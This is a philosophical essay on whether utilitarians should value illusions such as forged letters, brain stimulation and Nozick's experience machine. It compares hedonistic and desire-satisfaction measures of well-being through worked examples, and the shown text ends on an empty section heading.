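# Can utility be maximised by changing what people perceive instead of what they get?

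## What utilitarians maximise, and four ways to raise it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which people ought to make lives go as well as possible overall, counting everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham's original version, from the eighteenth century, measured how well a life goes by happiness and suffering. Many later utilitarians measure it by how far people get what they want. Happiness and the belief that one has got what one wanted are both states of mind, and wants can change. Someone who set out to raise the total might therefore try to change what people feel, believe or desire and leave the rest of the world as it is. Critics object that if a pleasant illusion scores as well as the real thing, the score doesn't measure what is good for people. Some utilitarians reply that it does, and others that their own measure doesn't give the illusion a good score. Who is right depends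 largely on what the total counts.

### Well-being and the instruction to maximise it

Every utilitarian theory includes an account of well-being, meaning how good a life is for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the importance of "for" with the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a good feature of the painting but not good *for* the painting.

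The other part is the instruction to maximise. *Types of Utilitarianism* (Chappell and colleagues) breaks it into four commitments. First, people ought to bring about the best outcome they can. Second, how good an outcome is depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Third, a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it. Fourth, the amounts add up, so giving the same benefit to five people does five times as much good as giving it to one.

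Someone can accept one of the two parts without the other. They can think that pleasure is all that makes a life good and still think that nobody has the right to drug people to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. So a case in which an illusion seems to benefit someone implies nothing about what to do until we add the instruction to maximise.

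Utilitarians mostly use "utility" to mean well-being, which is the sense at issue here. Economists often use it to mean numbers that represent a person's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that these numbers needn't represent happiness as Bentham conceived it. Their zero and unit are also arbitrary, so adding one person's numbers to another's requires a further judgement about how the two people compare. There is a long-running dispute over whether the numbers have any connection with well-being. John Harsanyi claimed to have justified utilitarianism with theorems about such utilities, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark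 objected that he had never established that connection. Greaves (2016) examines their objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*.

### Pleasure and desire

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into the three kinds that are now standard. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. If knowledge is on the list, a thoroughly deceived person lacks one of these goods however content they feel, so illusion is mainly a problem for the first two kinds of theory.

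Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. It is the best-known mental state theory, meaning a theory on which well-being depends only on what goes on in the person's mind. Someone who holds such a theory can agree that winning a Nobel Prize is good for the winner because of the pleasure it causes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Experience Machine*, its entry on Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives any experience one likes while the body floats in a tank. On this account, the prize does nothing for a winner who never feels the effects of winning. *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002) points out that, on a hedonist view, nothing that happens after a person's death can affect their well-being either.

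According to the desire theory, a life goes better for someone the more of their desires are satisfied. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke defines a person's preference that *p* as satisfied if and only if *p*. Satisfaction in this technical sense is not a feeling, and it doesn't depend on whether the person knows that *p*. If a man wants his old school to still be standing, and it is, his desire is satisfied even if he moved abroad forty years ago and has no idea whether the school is still there.

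Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. She then has to cancel the trip, so when it snows, she is no better off. Most or all desire theorists also agree that the stronger a desire is, the more its satisfaction is worth.

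Preference utilitarianism combines the desire theory with the instruction to maximise, so the right act is the one that maximises the total satisfaction of desires or preferences. Tomasik shows how to weigh preferences with a universe of only two beings. Chris wants to build domino towers, and Dorothy, whose desire is twice as strong, wants there to be none, so it is best that nobody builds them. Zinke stresses, however, that the theory as stated is neutral about whether one changes the facts to suit the desires or the desires to suit the facts.

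In ordinary life, hedonists and desire theorists would mostly recommend the same things. Tomasik guesses that what he selfishly prefers and what would make him happiest are the same about 90% of the time. Illusions are among the exceptions, and writing each theory as a sum helps show how it treats them.

### Four measures

Take one person. For each thing she wants for its own sake, let $s$ be the strength of the desire. Let $b$ be 1 if she believes that what she wants is the case, and 0 if she doesn't. Let $t$ be 1 if it really is the case, and 0 if it isn't. Her well-being could then be any of these:

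- pleasure: $\sum p$, where $p$ is the amount of pleasure in each of her experiences and pain counts as a negative amount
- believed satisfaction: $\sum s \cdot b$
- actual satisfaction: $\sum s \cdot t$
- both at once: $\sum s \cdot b \cdot t$

Summing pleasure is Bentham's way of doing it, with the amount in each experience fixed by how intense it is and how long it lasts. Actual satisfaction is the standard desire theory. (Some desire theorists don't sum at all, and ask instead which whole life the person most wants to lead.)

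Believed satisfaction is less familiar. Heathwood (2006) calls it Subjective Desire Satisfactionism in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. On this theory, a person gains whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes at that moment that it is the case, and her gain is proportional to how much she wants it. It is a desire theory, and it is also a mental state theory because $t$ does not appear in the formula.

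The measure that requires both comes from a worry about actual satisfaction. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly hoping he would recover, and never seeing him again. The stranger later recovers, which satisfies Parfit's desire, but it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life better. Heathwood proposes counting a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Multiplying $b$ by $t$ captures most of that idea, but a person can believe something true for a bad reason. Someone who believes a forged letter that happens to be accurate gets the full score, though it is hard to say she is aware that her desire is satisfied.

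### Ada and her brother

Ada's brother is missing. She wants him to be safe, and this desire has a strength of 10. He isn't safe, and she believes he isn't. Someone who wants to improve her life can do one of four things: rescue him and tell her; stimulate her brain so that she feels intense pleasure; forge letters in which he says he is well; or give her a drug that replaces the desire with an equally strong one for something she already knows is true, such as that the bridge she can see from her window is standing.

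All the numbers are stipulated. Ada's pleasure at believing she has what she wants is set equal to how strongly she wants it, and her pleasure from the stimulation is set 50% higher.

| Act | Pleasure | Believed satisfaction | Actual satisfaction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue him and tell her | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stimulate her brain | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forge letters from him | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
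| Give her the drug, if her new desire counts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give her the drug, if her old desire counts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rescue isn't the best option if we measure utility by pleasure, and the letters are exactly as good as the rescue if we measure it by believed satisfaction. Measuring it by actual satisfaction rules out both the stimulation and the letters, which is why many people think the desire theory is safe from this kind of objection.

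The drug takes up two rows because the facts about Ada don't settle whether to judge the result by the desire she has after taking it or the one she had before. By the later desire, she has everything the rescue would have given her. By the earlier one, she has nothing, because her brother is still in danger and she still believes he is, though she no longer minds. Her pleasure is 10 in both rows, since it depends on how she feels. Zinke's preference adjustment machine does the same thing to all of a person's desires, changing them until they match the world as it is.

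The last two columns agree in every row. They would differ only if the rescuer saved Ada's brother without telling her. His safety would then score 10 in actual satisfaction and 0 on every other measure.

Two choices behind the table are open to challenge. One of them, scoring a frustrated desire as zero, hardly matters. Heathwood gives a frustrated desire a negative score, so on his scoring the zeros for believed satisfaction would become −10. Making the same change for actual satisfaction as well would widen the gaps between the acts in both columns but leave their order unchanged.

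The other choice matters more. The table separates pleasure from getting what one wants, but Heathwood denies that they are separate. On his account, being pleased that something is the case consists in wanting it to be the case for its own sake and believing that it is. He describes his wife unexpectedly massaging his shoulders while he worked. He had no desire for a massage beforehand, but he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them, and he thinks his enjoyment consisted in that. If he is right, the stimulation pleases Ada only because she now wants to be having these sensations and believes that she is. She is in fact having them, so this desire is satisfied on every measure, and the stimulation would earn 15 in all four columns. The table avoids that result by scoring the stimulation only against her desire about her brother. But anyone who counts the new desire that the drug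 creates needs a reason to leave out the one that the stimulation creates, and it isn't obvious what that reason would be.

### A hundred forgeries for the price of one rescue

If believed satisfaction is what counts, a helper with only one person to help does equally well by satisfying her desire or by making her believe it is satisfied. Ada may be as well off with the forged letters as with her brother, but even then no one is required to forge them. That can change when one option takes more resources than the other.

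Suppose the helper has a budget of 100. A rescue costs 100, a set of forged letters costs 1, and a hundred people are in Ada's position. The budget buys either one rescue, worth 10 in believed satisfaction, or a hundred sets of forged letters, worth 1,000. A helper who maximises believed satisfaction forges letters for all hundred people and rescues nobody. Maximising pleasure favours the forgeries by the same margin. A helper who maximises actual satisfaction, or satisfaction that is both actual and believed, pays for the rescue, because it is worth 10 and the forgeries are worth 0.

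Forgeries produce more believed satisfaction than rescues whenever a rescue costs more than 1. At a price of 2, the helper could afford fifty rescues, for a total of 500, which is still less than the forgeries would produce. Believed satisfaction doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so even the smallest saving is enough to favour forgery.

This turns a puzzle about one life into an objection to maximising. On the usual maximising form of utilitarianism, as stated in *Types of Utilitarianism*, the act that produces the most well-being is right and every other act is wrong. Rescuing Ada's brother would then be wrong. Scalar utilitarians rank acts from better to worse without dividing them into right and wrong, so they wouldn't call the rescue wrong, but they'd still have to rank the forgeries far above it.

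The sum leaves out the brother, who has more at stake than his sister. If he gained more than 990 from the rescue, the rescue would produce the larger total. But the argument also works without a brother. Suppose each of the hundred people instead wants a particular painting in a distant vault kept from rotting. Then only the well-being of the people who care about the paintings is at stake, and a hundred forged reports that all is well produce a larger total than restoring one painting.

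Doubts about comparing utility between people do little to avoid this result either. Tomasik is right that adding up different people's desires takes a value judgement that the preferences alone don't supply, and Ada's 10 may not equal anyone else's. But we can rank the forgeries above the rescue without comparing people. Ada gets letters too, and on this measure they are worth as much to her as the rescue, so the forgeries leave her no worse off and the other ninety-nine better off.

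A utilitarian would most likely reply that real lies get discovered. *Types of Utilitarianism* reports that utilitarians almost universally advise against calculating the consequences of everyday acts one by one, and recommend rules of thumb such as "do not lie", because following them usually leads to better results. This seems like sound advice for an actual forger. But if each forgery has a probability $q$ of being discovered and is then worth nothing, the expected total is $1{,}000 \times (1 - q)$, which stays above 10 until $q$ passes 99%. The total would be lower if discovery also did harm, as it probably would. Ada would learn that her brother was never safe and that someone had deceived her, and people in her town would stop trusting letters. But these are all reasons to expect that lying will lower the total. Where lying wouldn't lower it, a utilitarian who measures well-being by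 believed satisfaction has no objection left to the letters.

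## Supplying the experience: hedonism and the experience machine

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them switch on the current by pressing a lever. With the electrode in certain regions, a rat would ignore its food, go straight to the lever and sometimes press it every few seconds for hours. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considers what a hedonist should think of people who lived like that. His discussion is in "An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics", his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), published a year before Nozick first described the experience machine.

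Smart pictures a bald man with electrodes in his skull that separately produce the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Hedonists usually explain that they prefer poetry to drink because poetry goes on giving pleasure and sharpens the mind, while heavy drinking ruins people's health. Smart doubts that this argument would work against the electrodes, since the current would bypass the bodily processes that make other indulgences wear people out. He then stipulates that the man does his full share of work, spends his evenings using the electrodes and suffers no after-effects. He also supposes that medicine, farming and engineering eventually become so good that most people can spend most of their lives this way. Smart concludes that a pure hedonist would have to say this was the society utilitarians had been striving for.

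This is a big concession for a utilitarian. I. J. Good had argued in 1962 that the same experiments reduced hedonism to absurdity. Smart doesn't go that far, but he doesn't want people to live this way either, and he tries to justify his reluctance by analysing the word "happy". He grants that the operator is contented and enjoying himself, but argues that calling someone happy also expresses approval, meaning that the speaker is content at the prospect of that person being in that state, and of being in it too. Most people aren't content at the prospect of becoming electrode operators, even if they know they would be perfectly content once they started. They can therefore refuse to call the operator happy without denying anything about how he feels.

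But a hedonist can give up the word and go on counting enjoyment. Smart has no further argument against someone who does, and doesn't think he needs one. He holds that moral words express attitudes, so two utilitarians who disagree about the operator differ in their ultimate attitudes, and neither is mistaken about the facts. A 1974 review of the book in the *Review of Metaphysics* describes his position as a middle ground between hedonism and ideal utilitarianism, the view that things other than pleasure, such as intellectual experience, are good in themselves.

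Smart sides with the hedonists on illusion. He imagines a universe containing one conscious being, who is delighted by the false belief that others are suffering terrible torments. Smart thinks this universe is better than one in which the same being grieves over the imaginary torments, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm. Smart doesn't discount the sadist's pleasure for depending entirely on a false belief.

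### Nozick's machine

Unlike the electrode operator, who knows that he is sitting at a switch, the person in the experience machine of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) believes that her experiences are really happening. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Nozick asks readers to ignore who services the machines and the few moments of distress before going in. Nobody has to stay out for the sake of others, because the others can plug in too.

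In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick revised the thought experiment so that the choice is for the rest of one's life. This removes the breaks from the machine, which some people had given as a reason for refusing, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person forgets having chosen, a randomising device can supply uncertainty, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick asks whether plugging in would be the best life, or tie for the best, as it would if nothing mattered except how life feels from the inside. He sets aside whether anyone can know that they aren't already on a machine, whether the machine's world is itself a real one, and whether plugging in would be better than a life of torture.

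Nozick never sets out his argument in numbered steps. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, does it for him:

1. A person would not do best for herself by going on the machine.
2. If hedonism is true, she would.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise depends on the stipulations, because hedonism favours the machine only if it gives more pleasure over the rest of a person's life than staying out would. The first premise is not about what anyone would choose. Bramble thinks Nozick offers no argument for this premise and expects readers to find it obvious once they imagine the case. Asking them whether they would plug in is a way of getting them to imagine it properly.

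A more familiar version of the argument is that people wouldn't plug in, so something besides experience matters to them, and hedonism is therefore false. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, points out that "matters" has two senses here. Someone with plans for the afternoon cares whether it rains, so rain matters to her in one sense, but nobody would infer that dry weather matters in the other sense, as a basic ingredient of a good life.

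Nozick doesn't make that inference. It would require him to assume the desire theory, and in 1989 he explicitly denies assuming it. He says that people desire contact with reality because it is important, and that it is important whether or not they desire it. Bramble concludes that Nozick means the machine to count against desire theories as well. In *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, however, Feldman (2011) suggests that the 1974 passage may work as a kind of Rorschach test, in which different readers find different arguments. Feldman himself finds mainly a claim about what people value there, although Bramble reports that Feldman admits the later book is about what is valuable.

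A better argument from people's refusals is an inference to the best explanation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. Most people refuse the machine in surveys, many care about living in the real world for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is worth caring about. But there are many rival explanations. People may fear a power cut or sadistic operators, or prefer whatever life they already have. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, points out that most people would also turn down an extremely happy and productive life, one that made others happier too, if it meant never seeing their home, family and friends again. Everything in that life would be real, so a dislike of illusion can't be why they refuse it, and it may not be why they refuse the machine.

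None of this bears directly on Bramble's first premise. We can suppose that the power never fails and the operators stay kind, and ask whether the machine would then be best for a complete stranger. Bramble expects most people still to say no.

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, proposes comparing two lives that are exactly alike from the inside, only one of which is spent in the real world, instead of asking whether we would plug in. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. If the life in the real world seems better, that is some reason to reject hedonism, though Lin doesn't think it decisive.

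Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, argues that this comparison unfairly makes one of the two options irrational to choose, and calls this the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 99% sure that hedonism is true. Both lives contain the same pleasure, so by choosing the real one she loses nothing and gains a 1% chance of something more. Her preference for it is therefore very weak evidence of what she thinks makes a life good. This objection works well against a choice between the two lives, but less well against Lin, who asks which life *is* better. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should answer that they are almost certainly equal, so if the real one seems plainly better to her, hedging can't explain why.

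### Accepting the machine

A hedonist can reject the first premise and say that plugging in would be best. The experience requirement supports this reply. It holds that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it affects their experience, and Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks it is the right motivation for hedonism. The machine can reproduce every experience someone would have outside it. If nothing else can affect how well off she is, the copy is exactly as good for her as the original life. If one dull afternoon in the copy is then replaced with an enjoyable one, her life on the machine is better than the real one. The argument works even if pleasure isn't the only good, as long as the new afternoon is a better experience than the old one.

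Bramble describes two reactions that are hard to reconcile. He finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone. He also finds it much more intuitive that two experientially identical lives are equally good than that someone halfway through her life would do best to plug in. But if a simulated afternoon is as good as a real one that feels the same, and a good afternoon is better than a dull one, then plugging in would be better than living through a dull afternoon. Anyone who shares both reactions therefore has to give one up. Hedonists give up the objection to the machine, while Nozick denies that experientially identical lives are equally good.

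Nozick also objects to measuring a life by its total happiness, because he thinks most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the second contained slightly more happiness in total. Even if he is right, this is no reason to refuse the machine, because one could program it to provide a life that keeps getting happier.

### Explaining the intuition away

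Accepting the machine would be easier if hedonists could explain why it seems so bad. Smart offers such an explanation for our disgust at the deluded sadist. If someone had given us an electric shock in childhood whenever we tasted cheese, we would now find cheese disgusting in itself. Sadists nearly always do harm, and Smart thinks our disgust at the harm has spread to the sadist's state of mind in the same way. Believing falsehoods usually does harm too, so a similar explanation might account for our reaction to the machine.

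Silverstein offers a more ambitious explanation of our intuitions against hedonism. As Bramble summarises it, our intuitions about well-being tend to reflect our desires, which grow or fade according to whether having them makes us happy. The desire to keep track of reality becomes strong because it tends to lead to happiness, while the desire for happiness for its own sake becomes weak because it tends to lead away from happiness. On this account, we have intuitions against hedonism because of what has made us happy.

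The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure motivates people, and that everyone who turns down the machine is a counterexample to it. This seems too quick. A dog that learned to come for biscuits may still come when there are none. Similarly, pleasure may have produced an attachment to reality that now leads someone to give pleasure up. Lin has a better objection, that the story wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. If we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, that doesn't show that our belief in the value of reproducing is more reliable than our other beliefs about what is good. Likewise, if pleasure shaped our other desires, that wouldn't show that pleasure is the only good.

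The philosopher Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, appeals to natural selection. Bramble reports his argument that early humans who valued honesty and authenticity were harder to deceive, and that those who cared about accomplishment were better hunters and gained more food and higher status. We may have inherited a tendency to value these things whether or not they are good for us. Crisp claims only that this throws their value "into some doubt", as *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) quotes him. Pleasure has an evolutionary history too. Crisp answers that people everywhere have sought pleasure, while how much they value individual accomplishment varies between cultures. But if natural selection had given us the desire for pleasure, we would expect that desire to be universal, so its universality doesn't make it more trustworthy.

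Moral judgement might also affect our intuitions about the machine. Someone who plugs in may leave behind people who need her, and if that is wrong, we may find it hard to think separately about whether plugging in is good for her. Bramble cites Heathwood's suggestion that judgements about other things contaminate our judgements about well-being in this way. Nozick tried to prevent this by stipulating that everyone else can plug in too. But Rawlette (2010) points out that intuitions don't always respond to stipulations, and recommends filling in concrete details that make the other considerations irrelevant. We could imagine a hermit with no dependants whom somebody connects by mistake while she is asleep. She has neglected nobody and didn't choose to plug in, so if she still seems worse off on the machine than in an ordinary, less pleasant life, disapproval of her conduct isn't the reason.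 Rawlette adds that, in the world as it is, people may get more pleasure by treating things other than pleasure as valuable in themselves. In that case, hedonism could itself justify the attitudes that seem to count against it.

Bramble asks three questions of people who offer these explanations. How does wanting contact with reality for oneself produce the feeling that it is good for people in general? Which intuitions about well-being are not contaminated, given that any theory has to start from some? And how do the explanations apply to people who lack the relevant desires? Bramble doubts that he intrinsically wants contact with reality, or that he values accomplishment in the way Crisp describes, and he still finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best.

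Hedonists should probably worry most about which intuitions they can trust. They need a reason to trust the judgement that pleasure is good, and that reason must not also support the judgement that a life of illusion is bad. Bramble's own case is less troubling, because he could have picked up the intuition from other people without having the desire that originally produced it.

### Discounting false pleasures

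Other hedonists reject the second premise, denying that their theory favours the machine. One suggestion is that people couldn't survive plugging in, because erasing their memory of the decision would break the continuity of their minds. But if others connected someone in her sleep, she would have no decision to forget, and Bramble thinks the machine still wouldn't seem best for her.

Bramble also considers whether the machine would have to leave out some of the pleasures of love and friendship, since these may depend on subtleties of speech and expression that artificial companions couldn't manage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick says that the machine supplies the pleasures of loving and being loved. Even without that stipulation, Bramble says, the missing pleasures would need to be too valuable for all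 the machine's other pleasures to make up for.

Fred Feldman changes the theory instead. On his truth-adjusted hedonism, a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being if she takes it in something true than if she takes it in something false. A simple way to write this is to multiply the pleasure she takes in false things by a discount $d$ between 0 and 1:

$$W = P_{\text{true}} + d \cdot P_{\text{false}}$$

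Suppose someone can choose between an ordinary life with 100 units of pleasure, all taken in things that are true, and a life on the machine with 300, all taken in things that are false. If $d$ is 0.2, the life on the machine is worth 0.2 × 300 = 60 units, so she should stay out. If $d$ is 0.5, it is worth 150, so she should plug in. The lives are equally good when $d$ is one third. The more pleasure the machine supplies, the smaller $d$ has to be for staying out to be better. If the machine can supply unlimited pleasure, staying out is sure to be better only if $d$ is 0.

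Even that might not be enough, because some of the pleasures on the machine could be pleasures taken in truths. Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, mentions mathematical principles, which are true in all possible worlds, virtual or real. A person can also enjoy sensations she really has. If 60 of the 300 units came from these sources, the life on the machine would be worth 108 with $d$ at 0.2, and plugging in would again be the better choice. The electrode operator has no false beliefs about what he is enjoying, so his pleasure counts in full. A truth-adjusted hedonist could therefore turn down Nozick's machine and still have to recommend Smart's switch.

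It is also doubtful whether Feldman's theory is still hedonism. Crisp defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for anyone, and that it is good only because it is pleasant. Feldman's theory meets the first condition, since a life without pleasure scores zero however much truth it contains. But it fails the second, because it allows two equally pleasant experiences to differ in value, so something besides pleasantness must affect their value. Lin shares this doubt and cites Serena Olsaretti and Michael Zimmerman, who raised it earlier.

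Feldman can't appeal to the experience requirement, because two people can have exactly the same experiences when only one of them is right about the world. Wendy Donner faces a similar difficulty. She defends hedonism by counting the cause of an experience as part of the experience, so that a pleasure on the machine is a different and inferior one even if it feels the same. Silverstein replies that this avoids Nozick's objection only by removing the substance of hedonism, which was supposed to be about how things feel.

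### Connecting everyone

Nozick asks his readers whether they would plug themselves in, but a hedonistic utilitarian has to ask whether to plug in everybody else, including people who have refused. If only pleasure and pain count, a refusal has no weight in itself. Smart notes that a man would be displeased today to hear that he must become an electrode operator tomorrow, even if he knew that he would be perfectly content from then on. His displeasure counts, but years of enjoyment would outweigh one bad evening, and connecting him in his sleep, without warning, would avoid the displeasure altogether.

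The natural reply is that connecting everyone to the machine would have terrible side effects. To see how strong this reply is, suppose an ordinary life contains 10 units of pleasure a year and a life on the machine contains 30.

If one woman plugs in, her family and friends lose her. If ten of them each lose more than 2 units a year, their losses outweigh her gain of 20. This is a reason against connecting people a few at a time, but it no longer applies once her family and friends have plugged in too, because nobody is left outside to miss her. Crisp describes a more sophisticated machine on which they could all share a single virtual world.

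Somebody also has to run the machines and grow the food. Suppose this work is dull and an attendant gets only 5 units a year. With one attendant for every four people on the machine, the five of them get 125 units a year in total, compared with 50 if they all lived ordinary lives. The total would fall below that of ordinary life only if each person on the machine needed more than four attendants. The need for attendants limits how many people can plug in at once, but people could take turns, as Smart's operators do, working by day and using the electrodes in the evening.

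The risk of error is a more serious problem. If a fault would leave a person in misery, at −100 units a year, the expected total would still favour the machine as long as the chance of this was below about 15%. But if everyone is inside, one fault could affect them all at once, and nobody would be outside to notice or fix it. The designers might also be wrong about whether the machine produces pleasure at all. A careful utilitarian would test it for a long time and keep many people out of it in case something went wrong.

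The most powerful of these replies concerns future generations. Smart worries that if everyone became an electrode operator, the human race might die out. Elsewhere in the essay he uses Adam and Eve to show how much that could matter, since if they stay childless the world may lose a limitless succession of happy descendants. On the numbers above, a generation that plugs in and has no children gets three times as much pleasure as an ordinary generation of the same size. If there would otherwise have been more than three such generations, counting itself, it has made the total smaller. (Smart prefers to count total happiness. Someone who maximises the average needn't regret the loss of generations who would have been less happy.)

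All of these replies depend on facts about the machine, which we can change. Suppose that it maintains itself, never fails, and lets children grow up on it from birth, and that nobody is outside to grieve or to do the work. Future generations then count heavily in favour of connecting everyone, because each person would have three times as much pleasure on the machine as off it. A hedonistic utilitarian who objected on their behalf would now have to support connecting everyone.

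It is also unclear whether the machine's occupants would be human. Smart saw that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, humans ought ideally to reduce their own numbers by contraception and raise many more sheep. He found this hard to accept. But if a machine could give a sheep as much pleasure as it gives a person, using fewer resources, the same reasoning would favour putting sheep in the tanks instead of people.

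Smart generally thought that such disagreements about ultimate ends make little difference to present decisions, because the higher pleasures usually have better effects. He conceded that this defence might not work "in a world made safe for electrode operators". According to a note by Silverstein, Smart later said that the worry about Nozick's machine reminded him of one that had depressed John Stuart Mill, who wondered what point life would have if utilitarians ever achieved everything they wanted.

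Connecting everyone to the experience machine by force is repellent partly because of the force. The happy life away from home that Kawall describes is entirely real, and it would still seem wrong to drag someone off to it. A hedonist who isn't a utilitarian can object to the force in both cases, so this part of the objection doesn't refute hedonism.

Suppose everyone has asked to enter the machine, and a utilitarian can pay either to connect them or to make their ordinary lives somewhat more pleasant. If hedonism is true and the machine works as described, she ought to connect them. Objections to force don't apply here, and anyone who still thinks she would be giving them a worse life has to rely on Bramble's first premise.

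## Supplying the belief that a desire is satisfied

The word "satisfied" has two easily confused meanings. A desire is satisfied, in the technical sense Zinke uses, when its object comes true, while a person is satisfied when she feels content. Either can happen without the other. Heathwood describes wanting Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and finding them far too sweet when he tasted them. He got what he had wanted but felt no contentment. Ada, reading forged letters from her missing brother, is content but hasn't got what she wanted.

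The claim that preference utilitarians should approve of the letters gets much of its plausibility from this ambiguity. Preference utilitarians say that we should satisfy as many desires as possible, meaning that the objects of those desires should come true. The letters leave Ada satisfied only in the sense that she feels satisfied, so it doesn't follow that preference utilitarians should approve of them. Ada wants her brother to be safe, and on the standard desire theory the letters don't satisfy that desire, because they can't make him safe.

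Ada probably also wants to stop worrying, and the letters satisfy this desire in the first sense, because she really does stop. A desire theorist should grant that this is worth something to her. But the rescue is still the better option, because it satisfies both desires.

This defence depends on what Ada wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the experience machine. The desire theory implies that plugging in would be bad for most people, who want to live in the real world, but would make life better for the minority who want to plug in. If all of Ada's desires were about her own states of mind, the standard theory would give no reason to object to the letters either.

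### Betrayal that nobody discovers

In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel imagines a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face. Nagel thinks the man suffers a misfortune even though he never finds out, and rejects the view that what he doesn't know can't hurt him. He argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so it would be odd to say that the unhappiness is what makes betrayal bad.

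A mental state theorist can reply that the friends are still to blame, because they took a serious risk of causing him pain. That reply doesn't cover someone who dies without learning the truth. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman dies believing that he has everything he wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, the respect of his community and a successful company. In fact his wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much from the company that it will soon be bankrupt. His life scores very high if we count the desires he believed were satisfied, even though almost none of them were.

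Weijers and Nicholls (2018) retell the story with two businessmen who think and feel the same things, though only one of them is right. Lin makes the same kind of comparison using the experience machine, and cites an earlier one in Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, although Crisp defends hedonism.

The businessman is in one way a better test than the machine, because a dislike of tanks and electrodes can't affect our judgement about him. But the people around him betray him, and disgust at them may affect how well we think his life went. In a version without the betrayal, his wife and children love him. The children emigrate and die when a storm sinks their ship, and he dies believing that they are thriving abroad. This is terrible for the children, but it is much less obvious that *his* life went worse. Perhaps the reaction to Kagan's story is partly a reaction to treachery. Or perhaps being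 loved was part of the businessman's own life in a way that his children's fate after they left was not.

### When the truth costs nothing

The freebie problem applies to all of these pairs, since anyone less than certain of hedonism has a reason to pick the real life when it costs nothing. Let $c$ be how confident someone is that hedonism is true, as a probability, and let $r$ be how much better contact with reality makes a life if hedonism is false. When two lives feel the same, the expected advantage of the real one is

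$$(1-c) \times r$$

Weijers and Nicholls offer a parallel in which two lives satisfy a person's desires equally well, but one is cheerful throughout and the other gloomy. A staunch desire theorist should still choose the cheerful life to be safe, and it would be strange to treat this choice as a refutation of the desire theory.

Weijers and Nicholls don't think Lin avoids the problem by asking which life is better instead of which one people would choose. They think choosing a life, preferring it and having a brute intuition that it is better are equivalent in most cases. They also describe intuition as a fast, unconscious process that works with probabilities. If they are right, someone could hedge without knowing it, and the result would feel like a plain judgement that the real life is better.

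But even an unconscious hedge should be small. If someone is 99% sure of hedonism and $r$ is 10, the real life has an expected advantage of only 0.1, which wouldn't explain a strong feeling that the deceived businessman did much worse than his counterpart.

Weijers and Nicholls would rather compare a real life with a deceived life that is more pleasant. If the deceived person gets $g$ more units of pleasure, hedging favours the real life only when $(1-c) \times r$ is greater than $g$. With $r$ at 10 and confidence at 95%, a figure they suggest tentatively, hedging no longer favours the real life once $g$ reaches 0.5. They propose describing one man who spends his whole life in a flawless machine, with very positive experiences, and another who lives in reality with slightly positive ones. People would then rate how good each life was for the man who lived it, from 1 to 10. This seems a better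 test of whether reality matters to people than the story of the two businessmen, although that story has the advantage of not involving a machine.

Heathwood replies differently to cases of deception. He thinks that a deceived life can contain much well-being and still score badly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement, and that we mistake its low score on those scales for low well-being. This reply works well for the businessman's company, which he failed to make secure, but less well for his marriage. His wife's infidelity isn't a failure of virtue or achievement on his part, and "dignity" would have to be defined very broadly to explain why it seems such a misfortune for him.

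### The stranger on the train

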